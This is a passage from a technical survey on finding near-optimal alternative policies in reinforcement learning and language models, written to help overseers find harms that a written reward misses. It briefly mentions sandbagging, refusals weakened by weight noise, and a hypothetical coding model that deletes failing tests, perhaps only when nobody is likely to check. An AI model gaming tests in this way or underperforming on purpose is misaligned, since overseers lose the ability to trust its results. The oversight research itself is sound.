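Checking every update in this way takes many simulated episodes. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) tried a method that requires less simulation. They changed PPO's critic, which predicts future return, to predict the whole distribution of returns, and penalised states where that distribution had heavy tails. They compared the standard deviation of post-update returns under this method, ordinary PPO and the rejection method.

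| Task | PPO | Update rejection | Tail penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| Half-cheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The penalty greatly reduced the spread on two tasks while keeping comparable returns, but increased it on the half-cheetah. Jabs and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps where the critic tracks changes in actual return poorly, and the half-cheetah was the task where the critic tracked them best. That explanation is tentative because it rests on only four tasks.

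Evolution strategies produced wider neighbourhoods than PPO in every setting that Nisioti and colleagues compared. Evolution strategies test many noisy copies of a network and move its weights towards the copies that score best, so they favour weights that still work when perturbed. On the half-cheetah, though, they reached lower returns than the reinforcement-learning methods, perhaps because the best solutions to that task are finely tuned.

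Nisioti and colleagues studied agents whose task changes, so they also measured the share of perturbed policies that solved both the current task and the next one. Overseers could adapt this measure by counting the perturbed policies that stay near-optimal under the written reward and also avoid a harm the overseers have listed.

A local search may find a better policy than the adopted one. *Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Exploration of Sparse Parameter Space* (2025) reports that, for five simulated robots, training checkpoints often had better policies nearby that training had missed. Finding one would raise the best known return and therefore the threshold.

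### Straight lines between policies

If we have two good policies, we can also test the weights between them. Let θ_A and θ_B be the two sets of weights. Points on the straight line between them have weights (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, with λ running from 0 to 1. Researchers usually define the barrier in terms of loss, the error that training minimises. The equivalent for return is

barrier = ½ (J(θ_A) + J(θ_B)) − min J((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B)

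where the minimum is over all λ. If two policies score 90 and 88 and the worst point between them scores 20, the barrier is 69.

Rahn and colleagues tested 500 pairs of policies from the same training run and 500 pairs from different runs in each environment, measuring the return at 100 points on the line between each pair. They counted a collapse wherever the return fell below 10 per cent of the lower endpoint's. They found almost no collapses between policies from the same run. In a set of examples chosen for similar returns, this held even for policies more than 100,000 updates apart. Collapses were much more common between policies from different runs. A smaller test on four Atari games gave the same pattern. The researchers suggest that each run may specialise in one family of behaviours.

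Some barriers between runs, however, may arise only from how the hidden units are numbered, since renumbering them changes a network's weights but not its behaviour. Suppose a steering network has two ReLU units. Unit 1 responds to a wall on the left and pushes the robot right, while unit 2 responds to a wall on the right and pushes it left. Swapping the units gives a second network with the same policy. Halfway between the two networks' weights, each unit responds equally to either wall, and its outgoing weight is the average of +1 and −1, which is zero. The halfway network therefore never steers, even though both endpoints do.

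A network with two hidden layers of 256 units, the size Rahn and colleagues used, has more than 10¹⁰¹³ equivalent orderings of its hidden units. Two training runs are very unlikely to produce matching orderings, whereas checkpoints from one run inherit their ordering from a common starting point. Rahn and colleagues interpolated between networks without first matching their units, so mismatched units may account for some of the collapses in return they found between runs.

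The remedy is to reorder one network's units before drawing the line between the two networks. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) give several ways to do this in *Git Re-Basin*. One pairs the units that respond most alike to the same inputs. Another compares the weights directly and usually takes seconds to a few minutes. After reordering, they found no barrier between two independently trained image classifiers.

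According to Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, that result held only for very wide networks with a particular kind of normalisation, although later researchers extended it to other kinds and to transformers. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that earlier studies supported only a weak form of the claim, in which each pair of networks may need its own reordering. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect by a straight line, although they believe ordinary training tends to avoid them. Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, so it is unclear how many of the barriers between control policies reordering would remove.

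### Curved paths

Even if loss rises along the straight line between two models, a curved path between them may keep it low. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) looked for such paths between independently trained models without reordering their units. They tested an image generator and a model that matches pictures with text. Their method moves a few layers of one model slightly towards the other, restores the usual spread of the weights, retrains briefly until the loss is low again, and repeats.

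The method produced a low-loss path for both kinds of model. However, the evidence covers only one pair of each kind, and a few layers did not fully reach their destination. Models along a low-loss path may also behave differently. Such differences would help an overseer, since each retrained point on a path between two policies is a possible alternative.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect connections between policies. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that, when the agent sees the full state, a continuous path joins any policy to an optimal one without the return ever falling. The proof gradually blends the occupancies of the two policies and finds the action probabilities that produce each blend. Because of the linearity described earlier, the return also changes gradually. For the delivery robot, the path from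 B to A raises the probability of taking A's turn at the fork from 0 to 1, and the return rises from 89 to 90. *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2023) proves that the set of policies above any given return is connected, both for policies stored as tables and for a class of neural networks.

### Routes on opposite sides of an obstacle

The policies in these theorems can choose at random between separate actions. Many robot controllers instead output a single steering angle, perhaps with a little noise. Suppose such a robot passes a pillar on the left, and we want to change its weights gradually until it passes on the right. If small changes in weights shift its path only slightly, some intermediate version must drive into the pillar.

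Cao, Kwon and Sadigh (2021), in *Transfer Reinforcement Learning across Homotopy Classes*, make this argument precise. Two paths belong to the same homotopy class if one can bend continuously into the other without touching an obstacle. They extend the definition by treating any set of states with a large penalty as an obstacle, such as the unsafe angles of a spoon near a patient's mouth. They prove that a continuous change in weights bends the path continuously if the policy and the environment both respond continuously. With small enough training steps, moving to another class therefore means passing through the penalised states, where the loss is high and the gradient points back towards the original route.

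The result depends on how we measure a change in a random policy. Suppose a robot chooses its side by chance and starts going right in 1 per cent more episodes. By most measures that is a small change, and the robot could switch sides gradually without hitting anything, which a robot with a single steering angle could not do. Cao and colleagues use a measure that records the furthest any part of the probability has to move, so this 1 per cent counts as a jump across the pillar. Their theorem is therefore compatible with the connected sets described above.

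Their experiments show that crossing is difficult but sometimes possible. In a navigation task with four obstacle sizes, retraining a policy to pass on the other side took 141,000, more than 256,000, 157,000 and 241,000 steps on average. Training from scratch took 55,000, 88,000, 145,000 and 77,000, although the results varied widely between runs. In a simulated lunar lander, retraining failed within 300,000 steps in both directions, while training from scratch took about 232,000 and 163,000. But on an ant robot, when the penalty covered a range of leg angles, ordinary retraining succeeded slightly faster than training from scratch.

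Cao and colleagues also propose getting the policy across by removing the penalty, letting the policy move through the obstacle, and then restoring the penalty gradually. In the lander, this took about 75,000 steps in one direction and 38,000 in the other. The method requires a simulator with an adjustable reward and someone who knows where the obstacles are.

An obstacle has this effect only if the written reward penalises hitting it. Our robot loses no reward by breaking the vase, so small changes could move its path through the vase and out the other side. Local search should therefore be better at finding ways around harms the reward omits than routes beyond obstacles it penalises.

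### What a local scan misses

If one perturbed robot takes route B and scores 89 again in fresh episodes, a near-optimal policy that spares the vase exists. If none of 1,000 random neighbours spares the vase, such policies may still exist. We can only be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of neighbours at that noise size spare it. Even a tiny share of such a large space may contain many policies, and a training method that follows a gradient might reach them easily.

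Adding random noise is a particularly poor way to find changes that require many weights to move together. In a network with 70,000 weights, a random step typically moves only about 1/265 of its length along any one chosen direction. Kiss and colleagues report that moving one trained image classifier a tenth of the way towards another, after matching their units, raised accuracy slightly, by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving equally far in random directions made practically no difference.

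Like any comparison based on recorded behaviour, a scan also misses differences that do not appear in its test episodes. It usually cannot reach policies from other training runs or routes beyond penalised obstacles. The results of Cao and colleagues suggest that training a new policy from scratch is often a quicker way to find these alternatives than modifying the old one to reach them.

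## Random search around the weights of a language model

A language model is also a policy, so an overseer can search around its weights in the same way as around those of the simulated robots' policies. Large language models have billions of weights or more, compared with tens of thousands for the robots' policies.

At each step, the model's input is the prompt and whatever it has written so far. Its action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a formula turns these logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Each answer is one episode. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average return is the model's accuracy.

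Many experiments use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the token with the highest logit. The same weights then give the same answer to the same prompt, so any difference between two perturbed models' answers comes from the weights. The difference can be large, because each token affects all the later ones. Suppose an agent tidying a computer is about to write a command that either archives old files or deletes them, with logits of 5.1 for archiving and 5.0 for deleting. A change in the weights that moves either logit by slightly more than 0.1 could make the agent delete the files instead of archiving them.

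### The density of better models nearby

Random search looks hopeless in so many dimensions, because a random step barely moves along any one chosen direction. It can still succeed if a great many directions lead to something useful, and Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, argue that this is the case around large pretrained models. They perturb a model by adding noise to every weight:

θ′ = θ + σε

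Here θ is the list of weights, ε is a list of independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and σ is the noise size. They then define the solution density as the share of perturbed models that beat the original by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[ s(θ + σε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

The function s is the score on a task. If the original model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and 30 of 1,000 perturbed models answer at least 65 per cent correctly, then δ is 0.03 for a margin of 5 points. An overseer can use the same formula with a negative margin to find the share of perturbed models that stay near-optimal relative to the adopted model. If the tolerance is 5 per cent of the original model's score, the margin is −3 points, and the share includes every perturbed model that scores at least 57 per cent.

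Gan and Isola measured density around models from Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Density rose steadily with model size. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, none of the perturbed copies of the smallest model matched or beat the original, compared with 64 per cent of copies of the largest. On Countdown, which asks for an equation that reaches a target number, the share rose from 8 to 60 per cent.

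The noise size may explain part of this rise, because the density experiments used σ = 0.005 at every model size and small models may tolerate less noise. With σ between 0.001 and 0.003, Gan and Isola improved the smallest model's GSM8K score from 39.9 to 54.1 per cent by combining many perturbed copies. A density of zero at σ = 0.005 therefore doesn't rule out useful models closer to the original weights.

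They also looked for the cause in a much smaller network that predicts the next value of a curve. When the network had been trained on many kinds of curve, 1,000 random perturbations of its weights produced many different continuations, some close to the correct one. When it had been trained only on straight lines, nearly all the perturbed networks continued the line in the same way. When it had not been trained at all, small perturbations had a negligible effect. If this carries over to larger systems, a policy trained on one narrow task will have less varied neighbours than one trained on many, but the experiment is too simple to establish that for robots or language models.

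### Specialists and generalists

A perturbed model that does better on one task could be better all round, or it could have gained on that task at the expense of others. To find out, Gan and Isola ran 500 perturbed models on seven tasks: four sets of mathematics problems, one of programming problems, one that asks for the sentences of a story in the right order, and one that asks for the type of a chemical reaction. They ranked the models on each task, calculated the correlation between the rankings for every pair of tasks, and defined

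spectral discordance = 1 − average correlation

Discordance is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and 1 if the rankings are unrelated on average. With seven tasks it cannot exceed 7/6, because seven rankings cannot all be strongly opposed to one another. Discordance rose with model size, and the perturbations that most improved one task tended to hurt others.

This part of the study is the closest to an overseer's question. A perturbed model could keep its mathematics score while getting worse at chemistry, and a written reward that covered only mathematics would not show the decline. However, discordance is an average over all the perturbed models, including those that score badly, and doesn't hold any task's score fixed. Discordance can also be near 1 without real specialists, if each perturbation just flips a few answers at random on every task.

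### Sample, select and vote

Gan and Isola turned these observations into a training method called RandOpt, which has three steps:

1. Make up to 5,000 perturbed copies of the model, with a noise size of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score each copy on 200 training questions and keep the best 50.
3. Give each new question to all 50 and return the most common answer.

The method uses no gradients, and the copies can run in parallel. The random seed and the noise size are enough to regenerate a copy, so there is no need to store 5,000 sets of weights.

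RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard training methods given the same training compute. With OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, accuracy on Countdown rose from 64.8 to 85.0 per cent, compared with 69.0 for PPO and 71.0 for evolution strategies. RandOpt's score came from a vote over 50 answers per question, while the other methods gave only one answer. When Gan and Isola took a vote over 50 answers for the other methods too, those methods reached about 79 per cent. RandOpt did much worse with only its best copy, and it failed on GPT-2, an older model with 0.1 billion weights.

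Some of the improvement was superficial. Gan and Isola attributed 19.0 percentage points of a 3-billion-weight model's gain on GSM8K to problems that the original had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and another 12.3 points to problems that it had got wrong. To an overseer, a neighbour that only formats its answers differently is a trivial alternative, even though its score may be very different.

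### How many draws a search needs

Suppose a fraction d of all perturbed models has some behaviour. The chance that N independent draws include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − d)^N

Setting this to 95 per cent and solving for N gives

N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − d)

which is roughly 3/d when d is small. A behaviour found in 1 per cent of neighbours takes 299 draws, and one found in 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. For one neighbour in a million, the search needs about 3 million.

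When the search is for a near-optimal alternative, d is the fraction of neighbours that both keep the score and show the behaviour. If 60 per cent of neighbours are near-optimal and 1 per cent of those show the behaviour, d is 0.006 and the search needs 498 draws.

The formula also assumes that the overseer detects the behaviour in every sampled neighbour that has it. Suppose 1 per cent of neighbours delete files on one prompt in a hundred. A test with 200 prompts catches such a neighbour 87 per cent of the time, which raises the number of draws needed from 299 to about 345. A test with 20 prompts catches it 18 per cent of the time, which raises the number to more than 1,600. If each neighbour answers each prompt once, the shorter test still requires fewer answers overall (about 33,000 compared with 69,000), so many draws with short tests can be a good way to start.

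These numbers are all for one noise size and one way of adding noise. Changing either can change d, even from zero to a substantial value.

### The same gains from a frozen model

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced RandOpt's gains and then tested how much of the network they needed to perturb. A language model is a stack of similar blocks, each refining the output of the one below. On Countdown, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 66.6 per cent in their set-up, and voting among copies with noise in every weight raised this to 90.8 per cent. Adding noise to any single block recovered much of that gain. Perturbing single components of the first block recovered at least 85 per cent of the gain in each case.

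Next they left all the weights alone. Each member of the group was the same frozen model with its own random bias, a list of numbers added to the logits:

ℓ′ = ℓ + σε

Here ℓ is the list of logits and ε contains one random number for each token in the vocabulary. A member keeps the same bias at every step and for every question, which consistently raises the probability of some tokens relative to others. With σ = 2, a value used for this model, a random number of 1 multiplies a token's probability by about 7.4 before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The rest of the procedure is the same as in RandOpt.

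They also tried plain voting, in which the unmodified model answers each question 50 times with ordinary random sampling. The table gives accuracy in per cent for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct under Gan and Isola's original test conditions, with 5,000 draws each for weight noise and output bias.

| Task | Original model | Weight noise | Output bias | Plain voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
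| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.0 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 38.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 62.8 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 |
| ROCStories (story order) | 64.0 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| USPTO (chemistry) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 36.3 |

Across four models and seven tasks, weight noise and output bias did not differ significantly on 22 of the 28 model-task pairs. Output bias was better on three of the other six and worse on three. The methods may still differ on the 22 pairs. On MATH-500 with the smallest model, for example, the data are compatible with a gap of almost 4 points in either direction. Three of the 22 pairs also provide little information, because on the chemistry task both methods scored exactly what a model would get by always naming the most common reaction type.

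Even so, the results make RandOpt's success much weaker evidence that the neighbourhood is full of experts. On the strongest model, most of the gain came from plain voting. Selection helped more with weaker models, where many unfiltered answers were unreliable. Selection can only help if each member keeps the same perturbation from one question to the next, as it does with both kinds of noise. Otherwise, a member's score on the training questions would give no information about its later answers.

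Dufour and colleagues also explain why noise in the weights should resemble noise in the logits. For small σ,

ℓ(θ + σε) ≈ ℓ(θ) + σJε

where J records how fast each logit changes with each weight. They looked at places where weight noise had changed the model's preferred token and checked whether this approximation predicted the same new token. It did so in 89.7 per cent of cases at σ = 0.001 and 75.9 per cent at 0.002, but in only 47.2 per cent at 0.004 and 25.3 per cent at 0.006.

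Gan and Isola measured density and specialisation at 0.005, where the approximation is poor, at least for the model that Dufour and colleagues tested. The argument therefore applies much better to RandOpt's gains than to the original density measurements. Dufour and colleagues write that the gains don't require useful structure near the pretrained weights, but they do not rule out that such structure exists. They also note that their language experiments stop at 7 billion weights and that larger models may behave differently.

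### What voting reveals about the individual models

An overseer looking for alternatives needs individual policies, but the individual copies scored only slightly higher than the original model. On 200 new Countdown questions, the original scored 67.7 per cent, randomly perturbed copies averaged 69.4 and the selected copies averaged 69.7. The best copy gained 11 points on the questions used to select it but only 2.4 on new ones, which shows how a search that uses a small test set can overstate improvement. Averaging the selected copies' weights into one model also helped little, scoring 68.4 per cent compared with 66.6 for the original in that set-up.

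These disappointing scores are encouraging for anyone looking for near-optimal alternatives. The copies scored about the same as the original but must have given different answers, because a vote among identical models gains nothing. If three models answer three questions and each gets a different one wrong, each model scores 67 per cent, but the majority is right every time. Something similar must have happened on Countdown, where voting raised accuracy above 90 per cent.

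So random noise can easily produce policies that score similarly but behave differently on particular questions. It is less clear whether these differences would matter to an overseer. Two models that make different arithmetic mistakes count as alternatives under a strict measure of behaviour, but neither is safer than the other.

### How often random search finds a chosen behaviour

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, ran a similar search on 18 language models from seven families. Besides GSM8K, they searched for nine behaviours, including answering in French, talking like a pirate, writing in bullet points and copying the prompt. Because these behaviours concern how a model responds, this study comes closer than the other two studies to searching for different conduct.

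For each noise size σ, they drew 300 perturbed models, scored them on 32 items, and tested the best 20 again on 64 new ones. They called a model an expert if, on the new items, it beat the original by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 and its answers remained fluent, meaning that at least half of all two-word sequences in them were distinct. The fluency condition excludes models that the noise has made repetitive. Because models tolerate very different amounts of noise, they chose the values of σ separately for each original model, according to how far the noise moved its internal activations.

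On GSM8K, the search found experts in 12 of the 18 models. On average, 20 per cent of the 20 retested copies qualified, or about four confirmed experts per 300 draws. This count does not give d in the search formula, because the researchers did not retest the other 280 copies.

The share of experts did not rise consistently with model size. It was 87 per cent for two models, with 3 billion and 9 billion weights, but 12 per cent for one with 27 billion, and no more than 3 per cent for ten of the 18 models. This doesn't directly contradict Gan and Isola, who compared models within one family and also counted much smaller improvements. A strong model may also have little room to gain another 0.10.

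Across the nine behaviours, 1.3 per cent of the retested copies were experts. The search succeeded for 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour, and all 12 involved copying, conditional copying or bullet points. It never found a model that answered in French, talked like a pirate or played a grumpy critic.

Gröger and colleagues did move the models measurably towards those three behaviours by training what they call a shift adapter, with 400 examples per behaviour. The adapter adds one fixed vector to the activations of each layer and leaves the weights unchanged. On 17 knowledge and reasoning tasks, the same method raised the models' average accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 per cent, matching a standard fine-tuning method that uses about a hundred times as many trainable numbers.

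They propose that pretrained models already have many abilities, and that a shift in the right direction is enough to bring one out. Random search would then succeed when a wide range of shifts works. To test this, they scaled and rotated each trained shift and counted how many of the altered versions kept at least half its effect. Random search found no experts in the quarter of cases with the narrowest range, but found them in 17 per cent of cases in the quarter with the widest.

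The evidence that random experts and trained shifts work in the same way is weaker. On GSM8K, the median cosine similarity between their effects on activations was 0.23, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A shift adapter trained on an expert's answers achieved 48 per cent of the expert's improvement.

Hundreds of random neighbours showed no sign of French, although a small amount of training could bring it out. If an overseer finds no harmful alternative in such a search, that is therefore weak evidence that further training would not produce one.

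### Safety behaviour under weight noise

Some studies add noise to a language model's weights and measure its safety directly. *HarmRLVR* (2025) describes a 2024 finding by Peng and colleagues that small random changes to a well-aligned model's weights leave its safety intact, but safety deteriorates sharply once the noise passes a threshold. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) warns that generic changes, including weight noise and rounding weights to save memory, may be enough to weaken safety behaviour.

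An overseer would want to know whether noise large enough to weaken refusals also lowers the task score. Suppose noise lowers a model's accuracy from 80 to 79 per cent and the share of harmful requests it refuses from 99 to 90 per cent. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, most of the perturbed models would count as near-optimal, even though they comply with harmful requests ten times as often. If accuracy collapsed first, the models with weakened refusals would fall outside the near-optimal set.

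Noise can also expose sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability. Gan and Isola considered whether RandOpt worked by undoing sandbagging and concluded that it didn't, partly because it also improved an OLMo model whose public training records show no deliberate sandbagging. Noise can produce a similar jump in score by correcting the format of a model's answers. An overseer who finds a neighbour that scores far above the adopted model should therefore read its answers before suspecting deception.

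### Searching for different conduct at the same score

Gan and Isola, like Dufour and colleagues, kept the copies with the highest scores and combined them. Gröger and colleagues looked for particular kinds of behaviour but did not require the model to keep its score on a separate task. An overseer who wants to find policies that score about the same but act differently has to change the procedure.

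Suppose a programming model earns reward when its code passes a set of tests. An overseer makes 1,000 perturbed copies of the model. Of these, 600 stay within the tolerance, and 12 of those 600 sometimes delete a failing test instead of fixing the code. If deleting tests has no effect on the average score, RandOpt's best 50 would include about one such copy, and the other 49 would outvote it. The overseer should instead keep all 600, skip the vote, and check each copy for deleted tests and any other listed harm. The overseer should then use fresh tasks to retest copies that appear to delete tests and copies close to the tolerance.

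Output biases are worth including in the search because one frozen model can serve every member, and they perform about as well as weight noise on most of the tasks tested. But a bias applies to the same tokens in every context, so it may miss behaviour that depends on the situation, such as deleting tests only when nobody is likely to check. Weight noise can in principle produce such behaviour, although Dufour and colleagues' results suggest that small amounts of noise also work largely by shifting the logits.

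When the overseer already knows which harmful behaviour to look for, a short training run towards it is a better test than random search of whether a small change to the weights could produce it. For example, the overseer can reward the model for deleting tests, stop training as soon as it does so reliably, and then check whether it has kept its original score.

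## Training new policies to differ while keeping the return high

An overseer who knows which behaviour to look for can train a policy towards it. Training can also find alternatives nobody has thought of, if the agent earns extra reward for behaving unlike the policies the overseer already has. Keeping the return high is difficult because the agent can most easily differ by failing at its task, as when a delivery robot delivers nothing.

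### Maximising difference under a limit on lost return

Let D(π) be the difference between a new policy π and the policies already held, by whichever measure the overseer has chosen. The problem is then to

maximise D(π) subject to J(π) ≥ (1 − ε) · J*

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise a single reward and have no direct way to impose the limit. The usual remedy is a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight μ that is never negative. It turns the two requirements into one expression:

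L(π, μ) = D(π) + μ · [J(π) − (1 − ε) · J*]

Training raises L by changing the policy and lowers it by changing μ. The threshold does not depend on the policy, so for any given μ the agent simply maximises D(π) + μJ(π). If D, like the return, is a sum of per-step rewards, the agent receives a combined reward at every step:

r_combined = r_d + μ · r

Here r is the written reward and r_d is the reward for being different. After measuring the policy's return, the algorithm updates the weight with a step size η:

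μ ← max(0, μ + η · [(1 − ε) · J* − J(π)])

Suppose the best return is 90 and the tolerance is 2 per cent, so the threshold is 88.2. If the new policy scores 87 and the step size is 0.1, μ rises by 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12, and return counts for more in the next round of training. If the policy later reaches 89, μ falls by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and difference counts for more.

A weight fixed at the start is simpler but can fail badly. Suppose the robot can take route A, with a return of 90 and a difference of 0, or wander, with a return of 40 and a difference of 10. It always takes A if μ is above 0.2 and always wanders if μ is below 0.2. The most different behaviour that still averages 88.2 is to wander in 3.6 per cent of episodes, but no fixed weight gives that mixture a higher weighted total than both pure routes. An adjustable weight keeps moving back towards 0.2, and the average return hovers around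 the threshold.

### SMERL and distinguishable skills

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, proposed an early method of this kind, called SMERL. It has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary agent and use its highest return as J*.
2. Train a new network that receives a skill number z as an extra input. Draw z at random for each episode and keep it fixed until the episode ends.
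3. Train a second network, the discriminator, to estimate from the visited states which skill the agent was using.
4. Add a bonus to the reward, but only in episodes whose return is within a fixed amount ε of J*.

The bonus at each state is

r_d = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill and p is the probability of drawing that skill. With four skills, p is 0.25. A state that gives nothing away has q = 0.25 and earns no bonus, while a state with q = 0.9 earns 1.28. The agent therefore gains by visiting states that other skills avoid.

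Kumar and colleagues wanted policies that could cope with a changed environment, such as one with an obstacle or a failed motor. In the new environment, the agent tries each skill for one episode and keeps the one with the highest return. They prove that the best policy for an altered task is already in the original task's near-optimal set if its return on the original task is within ε of the best possible and it follows the same paths in both tasks.

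Correcting a faulty reward is one way to change a task. If the robot's designers add the missing penalties, the best route becomes B, which scores only one point less than A under the written reward and crosses the same squares as before. The set of all policies within one point of A under the written reward would therefore include the one the designers want. However, SMERL finds a limited number of skills, so the theorem supports searching the near-optimal set but doesn't guarantee that the search will find B.

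The method has some practical weaknesses. The bonus is all or nothing, so with a threshold of 88.2, an episode that returns 88.3 gets the full bonus and one that returns 88.1 gets none. Someone also has to choose how heavily to weight the bonus against the written reward. With four skills, the bonus can't exceed log 4, or about 1.39, however far apart the skills are. Two skills that follow opposite walls of the same corridor could get close to that limit even if both break the vase.

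### Diverse Successive Policies

Diverse Successive Policies, a 2021 method by Zahavy and colleagues, replaced the all-or-nothing bonus with an adjustable multiplier. It builds the collection one policy at a time. The first policy maximises return, which sets the threshold. Each later policy maximises a difference reward while meeting that return threshold.

They also explain why rewarding distinguishable skills can depend heavily on where training starts. The objective is convex in a policy's occupancy, and maximising a convex function can leave a search stuck at a local maximum. For example, x² on the range from −1 to 2 has its highest value, 4, at x = 2, but a search that starts at −0.5 and always moves uphill stops at −1, where the value is only 1. Similarly, when skills are already easy to tell apart, there may be no small change that would make them more distinct. Different starting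 points and the randomness of training can reduce the problem in practice.

Their alternative uses successor features, the average feature values described earlier. One version of the new reward pushes each policy away from the average of the stored policies:

r_d(s) = −(1/k) Σ ψⱼ · φ(s)

The sum runs over the k stored policies. This fails when stored policies cancel out. If one robot keeps to the left of a corridor (position −1) and another keeps to the right (position +1), their average is 0 and the third robot gets no push in any direction. A second version uses the stored policy that gives the lowest reward in each state:

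r_d(s) = minⱼ [ −ψⱼ · φ(s) ]

In the corridor this equals −|x|, which is highest in the middle, so the third robot learns to walk there.

Zahavy and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking bodies with a threshold of 90 per cent. On a dog rewarded for standing, repeated training without a difference reward always produced a policy that stood on four feet. The second version of the reward produced several ways of standing on three legs, with high returns. On the two-legged walker, all but one of the policies met the threshold. The researchers judged the variety by watching videos and did not score it.

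Sometimes a new policy can differ from the earlier ones only by doing the task worse. Training with a fixed weight between difference and return might then swing between the two, whereas the constrained method should return a good policy that resembles the earlier ones. A failure to find a different policy is therefore easier to interpret with the constrained method, although it could still mean that training got stuck.

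### DOMiNO and repulsion between policies

Training policies one at a time can leave them less spread out than training them together, because the earlier policies stay fixed as later ones are added. Suppose each policy's behaviour is a number from 0 to 1, and each new policy goes as far as possible from the nearest earlier one. If the first settles at 0, the second goes to 1, the third to 0.5 and the fourth to 0.25 or 0.75. The closest pair is then 0.25 apart. Four policies trained together could settle at 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, with neighbours about 0.33 apart.

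DOMiNO, the 2022 method whose standing figures appeared earlier, trains all its policies together in one network. As in SMERL, each policy has a number that the network receives as input. Policy 1 is trained only on the written reward, and its current return sets the threshold for the others. Each of the others has its own multiplier, so training can focus on recovering one policy's return while making another more different.

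The difference reward pushes policy i away from its nearest neighbour, policy j:

r_d(s, a) = φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

If route A has the features (10 steps, 1 vase, 0 exits) and route B has (11, 0, 0), the difference is (1, −1, 0). Policy B then earns 1 for every step and loses 1 for breaking a vase, so an extra step is worth as much as sparing the vase. The threshold eventually stops the policy from adding steps, but the result still depends heavily on the scale of the features. Someone who cares more about vases can count each broken one as a larger number.

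Repulsion on its own keeps pushing for as long as the threshold allows. Zahavy and colleagues therefore tried a second version that multiplies the reward by

1 − (ℓ / ℓ₀)³

where ℓ is the distance to the nearest policy and ℓ₀ is the distance the user wants. At half the wanted distance the multiplier is 0.875. At the wanted distance it is zero, and beyond it the reward pulls the policies back together.

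On the standing task, the required share of return had much the same effect on returns for sets of different sizes, and a looser requirement produced more varied sets. The user could adjust return and distance almost independently. With fixed weights, policies switched abruptly from high return and no variety to high variety and poor return, as the wandering robot suggests. The researchers also combined their own difference reward with SMERL's all-or-nothing rule. This combination matched DOMiNO at some settings, but the best weight for ten policies produced no variety in sets of other sizes.

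They also tested whether the variety was useful by training ten policies, changing the simulated body or its surroundings, running each policy for ten episodes and keeping the best. After large changes, the chosen policy's return was about 1.5 to 2 times that of one ordinary policy.

A constrained search tends to use all the tolerance it has, because it gives up return whenever doing so makes the new policy more different. If DOMiNO runs with a tolerance of 10 per cent and finds a route that returns 81, the overseer should not conclude that avoiding the vase requires losing nine points, because Route B avoids it and loses only one. Running the search again with a tighter tolerance would show whether an alternative that loses less return exists.

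### Reward-switching optimisation

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, exchanged the two roles. Their method maximises return, subject to a minimum difference δ from every earlier policy:

maximise J(π) subject to D(π, πⱼ) ≥ δ for every earlier policy πⱼ

They argue that a continuous reward for difference distorts the task, so that training may settle on a policy that is not even a local optimum of the written reward. It also requires a well-timed reduction of the weights. Reward switching uses a filter instead. After each episode, the algorithm computes how improbable the agent's actions would have been under each earlier policy:

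NLL(τ, πⱼ) = − Σ log πⱼ(a | s)

The sum covers every state and action in the trajectory τ. If the total is at least δ for every earlier policy, the agent learns from the written reward. Otherwise, for that episode, it learns only from a reward for actions that the too-similar policies would rarely take.

Suppose the policy for route A gives its preferred action a probability of 0.9 at each step. A ten-step trip along A then scores 10 × 0.105 = 1.05. Suppose the same policy gives the turn onto route B a probability of 0.05 and, once on B, heads for the door with probability 0.9 at each step. A trip along B then scores 3.00 for the turn and 1.05 for its ten other steps, or 4.05 in total. With δ = 3, the algorithm rejects the trip along A and accepts the one along B.

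Zhou and colleagues report that six rounds on a hard StarCraft II map produced six visibly different winning strategies. They also report that their method was the first to learn the optimal policy in a set of stag-hunt games without specialised knowledge of the games. In such games, agents can settle for a safe, modest reward or cooperate for a larger, riskier one. Excluding the safe strategy forces later policies to use a different one.

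The method sets no minimum return, and Zhou and colleagues doubt that one is suitable for games whose stable outcomes can have very different payoffs. An overseer would therefore have to measure each policy's return afterwards and discard those outside the tolerance. The search could easily run for several rounds and find only policies that fail this test.

### Differences in actions and differences in states

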